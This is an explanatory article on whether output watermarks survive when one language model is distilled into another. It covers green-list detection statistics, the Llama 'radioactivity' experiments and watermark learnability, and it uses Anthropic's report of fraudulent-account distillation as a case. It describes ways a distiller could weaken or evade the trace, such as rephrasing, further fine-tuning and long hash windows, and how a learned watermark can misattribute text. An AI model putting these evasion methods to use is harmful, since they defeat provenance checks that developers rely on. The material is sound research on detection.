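# Do watermarks and fingerprints survive when a model is distilled into another?

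## Teachers, students and the places a mark can sit

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker, and it can gain much of the teacher's ability at a small part of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to offer customers cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the legitimate practice and alleges that three rival laboratories used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude models.

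A developer who suspects a rival of distilling its model will find it hard to prove. The student has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), and its makers rarely publish their training data. One response is to mark the teacher. A mark can be a statistical pattern in the text the teacher generates, a signature in its weights, or an odd behaviour that certain questions reveal. Whether the mark appears in the student depends on where it sits and on what passes from teacher to student, and both depend on how a language model produces text.

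### Choosing the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every one of them, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit $l_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

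A sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all the probability falls on "Obama" after "Barack", but it spreads over dozens of reasonable words after "The weather today is". Watermarks depend on this spread, because a secret rule can bias the choice without a reader noticing when several tokens would do about equally well.

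### What passes from teacher to student

The oldest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained a small model on all the probabilities that a large one gave to the possible answers, flattened somewhat to give the less likely answers more weight. Language models can be distilled in the same way at every position in a text. If the teacher gives token *a* the probability $q(a)$ and the student gives it $\pi(a)$, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$, which is zero only when the two agree on every token. The student therefore also learns how likely the teacher was to choose the tokens it didn't write. Gu, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that both models must cut text into the same tokens, and that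 the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders seldom get from a commercial model.

The second form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. This works with any two models. But the student sees only one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full distribution, so it takes many samples before a slight bias in the teacher's choices becomes visible in the data.

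In the third form, the student writes its own answers and the teacher judges them. The reason, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), is that a student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, and in the worst case the effect of small errors grows with the square of the answer's length. If the teacher's probabilities are available, it can correct the student token by token, and if it returns only text, it can still score the student's answers.

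Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show how that works. For each problem, the teacher model compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes four to twelve weighted criteria. It then grades each student answer pass or fail on each criterion, without being told where the answer came from. The reward is the weighted share of criteria passed. On one number-theory problem, an answer that met criteria worth 17 of 22 points scored 0.77, and one with an invented derivation scored 0.23. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

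Training on a teacher's scores can work better than training on its text or token probabilities. With the same teacher, the student averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition mathematics before training, 17.3% after training on the teacher's text, 32.8% after training on its token probabilities, and 45.9% after training on scores. The method is also used outside research papers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, one of the three laboratories, had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a source of rewards for training.

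A mark seems hardest to find in the third form. The student trains on tokens it generated itself, and the teacher influences it only through a list of passes and fails, so a pattern in the teacher's choice of words has no obvious way to reach the student.

### Where a mark can sit

An output watermark sits in the text a model generates. To read it, a tester needs a stretch of that text and the secret key, but not the model.

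A weight-level mark is stored in a model's parameters. The developer alters them slightly so that a calculation over certain parameters returns a signature. A tester needs the parameter file to run that calculation. Anyone can download this file for an open-weight model, but a tester normally can't get it if the owner offers the model only through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns text.

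A fingerprint lies in a model's responses to particular queries. The developer may train the model to give a fixed, unusual reply to a secret query, or look for a distinctive behavior the model already has. A tester who knows the queries needs only API access to check for the fingerprint.

The literature uses "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, count signatures in the weights as fingerprints too, and other researchers call watermarks fingerprints when they hope a student will absorb them.

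Most output watermarks are added by the sampling program as it draws each token and are not stored in the model. Someone who steals the parameter file and runs it with ordinary sampling code therefore gets text without the watermark. But if someone buys a few million watermarked replies and trains a student on them, the pattern is at least present in the training data. A watermark may therefore be useless against a direct copy but still help detect a student.

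### The green-list watermark

The best-known output watermark comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the sampling program does the following:

1. It takes the last *k* tokens of the text, the watermark window, and puts them through a hash function together with a secret key. The result is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same window and key.
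2. It uses that number to start a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary in two: a green list with a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax as usual and draws the token.

Then the window moves along by one token and a new split applies.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by $e^{\delta}$, so with δ = 2 each green token counts about 7.4 times as much. If γ is 0.25 and the model had spread its probability evenly, the green share rises from 25% to 71%. But if a single red token had 99% of the probability and the green ones shared the last 1%, the red token still gets 93%. The watermark therefore has little effect where the text leaves no real choice, which protects quality but makes the watermark faint in code and mathematics. This is a drawback because coding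 and reasoning were among the abilities that Anthropic's distillers wanted.

With *k* = 0, there is a single green list, and changing a few words does little harm to the mark. A longer window makes the text less repetitive, but each altered token then disrupts the scores of the next *k* tokens as well as its own. The number of green lists a student might have to learn also grows quickly with *k*. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible windows when *k* = 1 and 2.5 billion when *k* = 2, each with its own green list.

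Detection runs the first two steps again with the key and counts how many tokens are green. Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, of which 40%, or 80 tokens, turn out green. A writer who knows nothing of the key hits the green list a quarter of the time by luck, so the expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$. The passage is 30 tokens over, and

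$$z = \frac{80 - 50}{6.12} \approx 4.9$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the text has no connection with the key. It is about 5 in 10 million using the normal approximation and about 2 in a million using the exact binomial distribution. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z passed 4, a false-alarm rate of roughly 3 in 100,000, so this passage is well above their threshold.

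The p-value is the chance that an unmarked passage would score at least this high, not the chance that a human wrote the passage. A check of ten million unmarked passages should produce about twenty such scores. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent draws, an assumption real text constantly breaks. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a million checks on unmarked Wikipedia passages and got far more false alarms than the theory predicted. One passage about a genus of insects had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because the same few tokens kept recurring and each recurrence was scored green again. Exact counting and a rule that scores each combination of window and token only once brought the false alarm rate into line with the theory for every window length except zero, where a slight excess remained.

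A faint watermark takes a lot of text to detect. If a student had picked up only enough of the bias to choose green tokens 26% of the time, a tester would need about 45,000 tokens to reach the same z of 4.9. This is less of an obstacle when testing a model, because the tester can usually ask it for more text.

### Text, copy or student

People often confuse three questions: whether a text came from the teacher, whether a model is an altered copy of the teacher's weights, and whether a model was trained on the teacher's outputs. A test for one can be useless for another.

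The green-list count tests texts, and a positive result shows that a text follows the key's rule, which is slightly weaker than showing that the teacher wrote it. Gu and colleagues found that a student can learn to write text that the detector flags as watermarked, and they warn against using a watermark to blame a text on a particular model.

Tests for copies check whether one model's weights were derived from another's. The typical case is a company that downloads an open-weight model, adjusts it a little and claims to have built it from scratch. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to both models, count how often the next token agrees, and test whether the agreement is significantly higher than with each of several unrelated control models. Across more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the pairs they flagged were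 related, and they found 80–90% of the related pairs. They assumed that nobody was trying to hide the relationship.

A student's weights need not come from its teacher. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on responses from DeepSeek's own R1. Perfect tests for copying and for distillation would therefore trace this model to different sources, Qwen and R1 respectively.

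Distillation is by far the hardest of the three to establish from the suspect alone. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 usable students, whose teachers they therefore knew, and tried to pick each student's teacher out of four candidates. The natural method, choosing the candidate whose text the student predicts best, never picked the right teacher for the students of two of the three teachers, because some models' text is easy for any model to predict. When the researchers instead measured how much more predictable each candidate's text had become since an earlier version of the student, they identified every teacher correctly.

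That earlier version has to predate the distillation, and an outsider may not have it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the method on twelve public descendants of R1's students in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. It identified R1 as the source for all twelve on mathematics prompts when the comparison used the original base models, but for only three when it used an already distilled version instead.

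A watermark supplies the missing point of comparison. The owner of the key chose γ, so a model that never trained on the marked text should pick green tokens a fraction γ of the time, whatever other text or models it learned from. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a randomly chosen key and derive a deliberately cautious p-value, $\exp(-2n(g-\gamma)^2)$, where *g* is the green share over *n* test contexts. With γ = 0.25, a 40% green share over 200 contexts gives a p-value of about 1 in 8,000, some fifty times larger than the exact count gives.

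The meaning of *g* depends on the tester's access to the suspect model. With open access, the tester can read the model's token probabilities and add up the share that falls on green tokens. With closed access, the tester has only generated text and must sample tokens and count the green ones. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) stress in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that both tests are now of a model, so the p-value is the probability of a result this strong if that model had not been trained on the marked outputs.

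## Watermarked text that leaves a trace in the student: the 2024 Llama experiment

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the green-list watermark to recognise texts. In February 2024 Sander and colleagues, a team from Meta and two French research institutions, published an experiment on what happens when someone trains a second model on watermarked texts. They ran a watermarked teacher, trained students on known amounts of its output, and then tried to distinguish these students from an unmarked one using only the means an outside tester might have. They called text "radioactive" if it left a detectable trace in the student, a word Sablayrolles and colleagues had coined in 2020 for marked training images.

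### One teacher and six mixtures

The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, an open-weight chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters. It generated the training data using the Self-Instruct method, in which the prompt gives an instruction and three examples of a task with its answer, and the model writes the next twenty pairs. The researchers discarded unfinished answers and near-duplicates and kept 100,000 pairs, about 14 million tokens. They made two sets of this size, one with ordinary sampling and one with the green-list watermark at γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and *k* = 2. With these settings, the previous two tokens determined which quarter of the vocabulary was green, and the bias multiplied the weight of each green token by about 20.

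At this strength, the watermark is easy to detect in the text itself. About 100 tokens were enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁶, which requires about 48 green tokens, compared with the 25 expected by chance.

The student was Llama-1-7B. Meta had trained it on different data from Llama-2, so a resemblance between the two would not simply come from a shared starting point. The researchers mixed their two sets into six training sets of equal size, with 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100% of the data watermarked, and trained one student on each for three passes through the data.

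The watermark did little visible harm to the students, so someone who bought the data would have had little reason to suspect it was marked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama-1 scored 28.4% before this training, 33.6% after training on unmarked pairs, 35.0% when half the pairs were marked and 31.0% when all of them were. There was only one student per mixture, so it's hard to say whether the watermark caused the drop to 31.0%. The average over four other tests stayed between 15.5% and 15.9% whatever the mixture.

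### Habits tied to two-token windows

None of the students saw the key or learned the rule behind the green lists. They learned only which tokens tend to follow which. Suppose that after the two tokens "reduce your" the key makes "waste" green and "emissions" red. The teacher then writes "waste" more often, and a student trained on enough such sentences picks up the preference. That preference doesn't carry over to "cut your", because the hash function gives that window an unrelated green list. The trace in the student is therefore a large collection of small preferences, each specific to one window.

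The Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about a billion possible two-token windows. A training set of 14 million tokens can contain at most 14 million of these, or 1.4%. Because common phrases recur, windows from the training set appear in the student's output far more often than that figure suggests. But many of the student's tokens still follow a window that never appeared in the watermarked text, and those tokens are green a quarter of the time, the same rate as in unwatermarked text.

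For this reason, running the ordinary watermark detector on the student's output works poorly. When only a small share of the training data was watermarked, Sander and colleagues could hardly get a p-value below 0.1 this way.

Some arithmetic shows what a better test has to do. Suppose that a student picks green tokens 27% of the time, where chance gives 25%. Over *n* tokens, the excess in standard deviations is

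$$z = \frac{(0.27 - 0.25)\,n}{\sqrt{n \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.046\sqrt{n}$$

The student produces 27% green tokens instead of the expected 25%, a difference that can be detected only in a long enough text. In 200 tokens, it produces 54 green tokens instead of 50, and *z* is 0.65. An unmarked model would score at least that high about one time in four, so the trace can't be detected. In 10,000 tokens, the student produces 2,700 instead of 2,500, and *z* is 4.6, which an unmarked model would reach by chance about twice in a million.

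Scoring more tokens strengthens the test, and so does scoring tokens where the student's bias is larger than average. Sander and colleagues did both. In some tests they scored 600,000 tokens, and at that length a green share of only 25.24% is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵. But a tiny error in the 25% share expected without a trace would look the same as a trace, so much of the work went into ruling that out.

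### What "radioactive" means, and what the tester has

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity for both texts and models. A set of texts is α-radioactive for a given statistical test if the test's null hypothesis covers every model that did not train on those texts and the test can reject that hypothesis with a p-value below α. A teacher model is α-radioactive under the same conditions, with the teacher's outputs in place of the texts. A small α such as 10⁻⁶ means strong radioactivity, and an α of about 0.5 means the test detects none.

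The p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution with probability γ. If a model that was never trained on watermarked text could violate this hypothesis, rejecting it would not be evidence of how the suspect model was trained. The researchers therefore had to show that the hypothesis holds for every such model.

Sander and colleagues set up four tests, which differ in whether the tester can read the suspect's token probabilities (open or closed access) and whether the tester has the texts that the suspect trained on (supervised or unsupervised). The supervised case arises when the distiller used an account that the teacher's owner can identify, and the owner kept everything the teacher wrote for it. If the owner can't tell the distiller from other customers, they can only have the teacher write new text of a similar kind.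 Sander and colleagues consider this unsupervised case the most realistic.

In intermediate cases, the student trained on only some of the texts in the owner's files. The paper calls this share the *degree of supervision*, *d*. If the owner has a million suspicious answers on file and the distiller used ten thousand of them, *d* is 1%.

### Reading mode and the filter

With open access, the tester doesn't need the student to write anything. Sander and colleagues call their method "reading mode", and it works as follows:

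1. Take text that the teacher wrote with the watermark on, and run it through the suspect model.
2. At each position, note which next token the suspect considers most likely, given everything before it. This may or may not be the token that the teacher wrote there.
3. Use the key and the two preceding tokens of the teacher's text to work out the green list for that position.
4. Count one point if the suspect's preferred token is on the list.

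Each position gives the suspect a context in which the watermark pushed the teacher towards some tokens and away from others. If the suspect trained on the teacher's outputs, it is most likely to have learned this bias in these contexts. Reading mode also takes little compute. About 2,000 passes over texts of 256 tokens gave 500,000 predictions, of which 225,000 remained after the researchers removed repeats.

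With closed access, the tester can only examine text that the student generates. The researchers prompted each student with instructions from the teacher and collected about 1.5 million tokens of answers. They then listed the two-token windows that occur in the teacher's watermarked text and ignored any token whose window was not on the list. The list came from the files kept on the distiller in the supervised test, and from 100,000 new pairs generated by the teacher in the unsupervised test. About 600,000 tokens remained after filtering and removing repeats.

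The filter helps, though less than reading mode does. When 1% of the training data was marked and the tester had the texts, 75,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it. In another comparison, with 10% marked data and ten separate batches of answers, the average exponent of the p-value improved only from −4.7 to −5.2 with a filter list from new text and to −5.5 with one from the training texts. The worst of the ten batches gained more, going from −1.9 to −3.7 with the training texts, which matters to a tester who can run only one batch.

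### Why repeated tokens must go

Language models repeat themselves and copy what is in front of them, and both habits break the binomial calculation's assumption of independent draws.

The remedy for ordinary repetition is to score each combination of window and token only once, as Fernandez and colleagues did with the Wikipedia passages.

Copying is a problem only when testing models, because the tester feeds watermarked text to the model being tested. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage in which "The weather is nice" occurs twice and "nice" is green after "weather is". Any competent model that reaches the second "The weather is" will predict "nice", since it has just read the sentence. The same thing happens with closed access if a watermarked question asks the model to repeat something. The repeated words are green because the teacher wrote them, so a model that was never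 trained on the teacher's output appears to have been. The remedy is to skip any token whose window has already appeared in the text that the model is reading.

The size of this effect surprised me less than it probably should surprise a judge.

The researchers also ran the tests on a student that had seen no marked text. A sound test should give such a student p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. When they scored each combination once but allowed copying, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ for the closed test and 0.053 for the open test. When they also disallowed copying, the averages were 0.42 and 0.46. Without that second rule, the closed test would have given overwhelming but false evidence that the student had copied the teacher.

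Sander and colleagues also prove that the two rules are enough. The hash function makes each new combination of window and token green with probability γ, as if by a fresh random draw. If the combination occurs neither in the model's training data nor in the text in front of it, the model's output cannot depend on that draw, so the count of green tokens follows the binomial distribution.

The proof averages over all possible keys, but a real owner uses only one. Some phrases are much more common than others, and a particular key may happen to make slightly too many of the common ones green. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, found that this can move the green share of unmarked text from 0.5 to 0.505. Over 600,000 tokens, this shift gives a *z* of 7.7 and a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a model that never trained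 on the teacher's outputs. To avoid this, they try 50 keys on unmarked text before using any and keep the one whose p-values are spread most evenly. An owner who skipped this step could still check the key by running the test on models older than the teacher, which can't have trained on its outputs.

The test can give false positives when applied to other watermarks. In the same work, WaterMax, a scheme that writes several natural continuations and keeps the one with the most green tokens, gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a model that had not been trained on its output. WaterMax favours text where the natural next word is already green, and a model can predict those words without having been trained on watermarked text. On text with the ordinary green-list watermark, the same check gave a p-value of 0.93.

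### How much marked text is enough

The table shows how little marked data each test needed. One percent of the training data is about 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs.

| Access to the student | Texts the tester has | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Training texts | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed | Training texts | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open | Similar texts | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
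| Open | Similar texts | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Closed | Similar texts | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

Detection is easier in the first two rows because a student prompted with its own training questions tends to repeat the answers it trained on, including their watermark. The last row matters most for a commercial chatbot whose makers deny training on the teacher's output, and there the test still works if a tenth of the training data came from the teacher. Open access also gives stronger evidence from the same amount of output. With 10% watermarked training data and 250,000 generated tokens, the average p-value was about 10⁻¹² with open access and 10⁻³ with closed access.

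Partial knowledge of the training texts helps only once the student has trained on a large enough share of the texts on file. With 5% marked data and open access, the p-value was 10⁻⁵·⁸ when that share was 0.1%, 10⁻⁶·⁵ at 1%, 10⁻¹⁶ at 5% and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10%.

These figures are averages of the exponent over ten runs, which Sander and colleagues acknowledge is not quite a p-value. The ten runs tested the same student on ten different batches of text, because training ten students for each mixture would have been too expensive. The spread between runs therefore shows how much the choice of test text matters, but not how much the trace would vary if the student were retrained.

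### What strengthens the trace and what weakens it

The length of the watermark window makes the biggest difference. Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue the openings of Wikipedia articles, trained Llama-1-7B on the continuations, all of them watermarked, and ran the closed test on 30,000 tokens. The table gives the average exponent of the p-value, so −6.4 means 10⁻⁶·⁴.

| Window *k* | Teacher's text (100 tokens) | Student (30,000 tokens) |
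|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −43.7 |
| 2 | −6.4 | −10.2 |
| 4 | −6.7 | −1.4 |

The watermark is about as easy to find in the teacher's text at *k* = 4 as at *k* = 2, but at *k* = 4 it nearly disappears in the student. Four tokens can form about 10¹⁸ different windows, so each one rarely recurs in the training data, and the student has little chance to learn a habit for it or to encounter it again during the test. A distortion-free watermark by Aaronson and Kirchner behaved the same way, with exponents of −47.2, −18.4 and −2.8. A short window is therefore better for catching students, although very short ones distort the text more. *TextSeal* (2026), a newer watermark, uses a window of three in its main tests, a length that the Llama experiment didn't cover.

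The trace was stronger when the student trained at a higher learning rate or made more passes over the data. The student trained only on marked pairs had an exponent of −32.4 over 10,000 predictions, scored in reading mode on new text from the teacher. This corresponds to a green share of roughly 30%, much closer to chance than to the teacher's share. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, brought the exponent to −49.6 at five times the original rate and −58.0 at ten times. The exponent was −20.8 after one pass over the data, −29.2 after two and −34.8 after four. Q-LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone, weakened the trace to −11.0. A student with 13 billion parameters gave −33.2, almost the same as the smaller one.

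The strength of the trace also depends on what the distiller mixes in with the marked text. In the main experiment, the other pairs came from the same teacher without its watermark. When Sander and colleagues replaced them with human-written instructions and kept the marked share at 10%, the exponent went from −15 to −32. They guess that human text shares fewer phrases with the teacher's, so it does less to overwrite the habits the student learned from the marked text. If they're right, the main experiment was a hard case for detection, and a distiller who mixes a teacher's answers with material from elsewhere may leave a clearer trace.

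A tester may not know what kind of text the distiller collected. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a student on marked English and tested it in five languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, 10⁻⁷·⁸ in French, 10⁻⁵·⁷ in Spanish, 10⁻⁴ in German and about 0.01 in Catalan. A tester can combine all five results with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and compares the total with what would be expected from a model not trained on marked text. The combined p-value was still below 10⁻⁵⁰, so including the four other languages barely weakened the evidence.

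The distiller can also try to remove the trace by training the student further. Sander and colleagues took the student trained with 10% marked data and trained it again, with the same settings, on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. The same weakening would leave no significant evidence in a student that started near 10⁻⁵, as in the closed test with the same marked share. The researchers mention two other defences but tested neither. One is rephrasing the teacher's answers before training, and the other is using a training method that limits what the model can learn from any single example. Rephrasing seems to me the more serious threat, since the watermark consists of the teacher's exact choice of tokens.

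The trace can also carry a message. A method by Yoo and colleagues splits the vocabulary into four parts after each window, and the hidden message determines which part gets the bonus. Sander and colleagues recovered messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits from students' text, more accurately when the messages were shorter and the marked share was larger. An owner could give each customer a different message, and the message recovered from a suspect model would then identify the account that collected the data.

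### Earlier ways of testing a student

Before this experiment, the main way to find out whether a model had trained on given texts was membership inference, which relies on a model usually predicting its training texts better than comparable new ones. For their baseline, Sander and colleagues cut the suspected texts into 256-token pieces and measured the student's loss on each, which is its average error in predicting the next token. They corrected for how far a compression program could shrink each piece, so that simple text would not be mistaken for memorised text. They did the same with new text from the same teacher and compared the two sets of losses with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

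Membership inference works very well if the student trained on enough of the texts the tester holds. When the student had trained on 5% of them, membership inference gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, while the watermark test gave 10⁻¹⁶. At 1%, membership inference gave about 0.25, no better than chance, while the watermark test still gave 10⁻⁶·⁵. Membership inference stops working at around 2%. It also needs the student's token probabilities, so it can't test a model behind an API. Its one clear advantage is that the owner doesn't need to have watermarked anything beforehand.

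In 2022 Xuanli He and colleagues had already tried marking API output by replacing certain words with chosen synonyms, then checking whether a suspect model used those synonyms unusually often. Their calculation assumes that natural text uses each synonym at a fixed rate, and this assumption fails on long texts. Sander and colleagues ran the published code on unmarked pairs and found that longer samples gave stronger false evidence of marking, with p-values of 0.76 for 10 lines, 0.16 for 100, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 500 and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000.

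Xuandong Zhao, Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li proposed a different mark in 2023, a signal in the token probabilities that depends on the prompt. Their detection method assumes that the tester has texts from the suspect model's training data. It compares the signal with a threshold set by experiment, so it doesn't yield a p-value. It also doesn't cover the case where the distiller hid among other customers.

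### How far the result reaches

The models were small even for 2024. The students had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and all the teachers came from the Llama-2 family. Larger teachers from that family left nearly the same trace, with exponents of −31.1 and −31.7 against −32.4 for the smallest. Llama-1 and Llama-2 also use the same tokenizer. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) lists the reliance on a shared tokenizer as a weakness of the method, because the test scores specific tokens after specific windows, and a student with a different vocabulary doesn't have the same tokens.

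The students also learned from marked text only during fine-tuning, the short final stage in which a finished model trains on a small set of examples. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested pre-training, the long first stage. They trained models with one billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens and added watermarked exam questions to the training data. The p-value fell below 10⁻³ once the leaked questions had raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5%. This was the most favourable of the four settings, since the testers had open access to the models and had the exact questions.

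Even then, the test can fail when the watermark is weaker and there are fewer repetitions. *STAMP Your Content* compared it with a rival method on two leaked benchmarks, with δ = 2 and four repetitions of each question, and the test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, so it detected neither leak. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a later method for closed access. It reports that a student learns the watermark's preferences mainly at positions where several next tokens are about equally likely, so its test uses a separate model to find those positions and scores only the tokens there.

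## Students that write watermarked text themselves

Sander and colleagues needed thousands of tokens from a student, and often the teacher's texts, to detect a trace of the watermark. Gu and colleagues, at Stanford, trained students whose text the ordinary detector would flag as watermarked from a single short passage, even though the students used normal sampling code and had no access to the key.

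They wanted this mainly for open-weight models, whose users can leave the watermark out of the sampling program. A model that had itself learned the preference would keep writing marked text under any sampling program.

### Two training objectives

The first method trains the student on probabilities. Let $q_w$ be the teacher's probabilities after the watermark has shifted them, and $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities of a student with weights θ. Training minimises

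$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_w(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where *D* is a set of texts and $x_{<t}$ is everything before position *t*. The texts only supply contexts, so they can be ordinary human writing with no watermark in them. Gu and colleagues used web pages. Llama 2 7B was both teacher and student, which means that the student began as an exact copy of the teacher and had only the watermark left to learn.

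The second method needs only text. The teacher generated 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, and the student was trained on them to minimise the usual language-modelling loss, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. With either method, the student processed about 164 million tokens, about twelve times as many as were in the training set of the Llama experiment.

The researchers then had each model continue 5,000 news articles for 200 tokens and ran the detector on each continuation separately. The table gives the median p-value, which is 0.5 for an unmarked model.

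| Watermark | Teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, *k* = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Green list, *k* = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson, *k* = 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
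| Aaronson, *k* = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson, *k* = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the second row, with γ = 0.25, the p-values correspond to the teacher picking green tokens about 54% of the time and the students about 44% and 41%. That is easily enough to detect the watermark in a 200-token passage. At *k* = 2 the teacher's watermark is just as strong, but the students' green share drops to roughly 29%, and a typical passage no longer shows clear evidence of the watermark.

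Gu and colleagues also tried a scheme by Kuditipudi and others that doesn't depend on the preceding tokens. It works through a secret list of 256 sets of random scores, one set for each position in the text. When every text started at the same point in the list, text from both students had a p-value of 10⁻⁴, the lowest the test could return. When the starting point varied among 256 possibilities, the p-value was still 10⁻⁴ for the student trained on text, but 0.08 for the one trained on probabilities. Gu and colleagues suspect that the first student learned something from whole texts, each with one consistent starting point, that the second couldn't learn from isolated predictions on human writing.

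Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes the model choose its likeliest tokens more often, strengthened the learned watermark. At a temperature of 0.5, the median p-value for the *k* = 1 student trained on text fell from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, presumably because training had already pushed many green tokens to the top of its ranking. The watermark also survived random edits to 20–30% of the tokens.

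The two students wrote slightly worse text than the teacher, and their watermark was weaker. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts a text, was 11.8 for Llama 2 7B without a watermark, 16.5 for the teacher with *k* = 1 and δ = 2, and 17.6 and 19.2 for the students.

Training on watermarked text also works between unrelated models. Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia 1.4B, which is a fifth the size of the teacher and uses a different tokenizer. Its passages had a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶ at *k* = 1 and 0.1 at *k* = 2, close to the results for the Llama student. The different tokenizer didn't matter because the detector splits the finished text into Llama's tokens before counting. The objection that a watermark test needs a shared tokenizer therefore applies mainly to reading mode. However, the watermark raised Pythia's perplexity substantially, from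 26.4 to 34.7 when it was added during sampling and to 56.0 when Pythia learned it from Llama.

### Why a heavy watermark is easier to learn

A student trained on text picks up the teacher's bias by averaging over many positions that share a green list. How quickly it does so depends partly on the size of the bias. Where the teacher spreads its probability evenly, halving δ from 2 to 1 cuts the rise in the green share from 46 percentage points to about 23. The number of examples needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, so the weaker watermark should need about four times as much text.

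How well a student learns the watermark also depends on how often it sees the same list. At *k* = 0 there is only one list, so all 164 million tokens are examples of it, and the students match the teacher. At *k* = 1 there are 32,000 windows, with about 5,000 examples each on average. At *k* = 2 there is only one example for every six windows, so the student learns little.

The hash function in this experiment adds the index numbers of the two preceding tokens. Only about 64,000 sums are possible, so moving from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 merely doubled the number of green lists, yet learning collapsed. A student has no practical way of discovering that two unrelated pairs of tokens have the same sum, so it must learn the green list for each pair separately. Generalising across pairs doesn't help, because every token is green for a quarter of them and the biases cancel.

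The student trained on probabilities also failed at *k* = 2, even though it received the full distribution at each position, without sampling noise. The missing windows therefore seem to be a larger obstacle than the noise.

This is consistent with the success of the Aaronson watermark at *k* = 2, even though that scheme is distortion-free. The key gives every token a random score for each window, and the sampler picks the token with the best combination of score and probability. Averaged over keys, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But a teacher uses one key, so it always makes the same choice when the window and the probabilities are the same. In the teacher's passages, 34% of three-token sequences were repeats, against 3% for the unmarked model. The student trained on them repeated itself just as often. A student can learn the strong, consistent changes that a single key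 makes to the text, which are also the changes a reader is most likely to notice.

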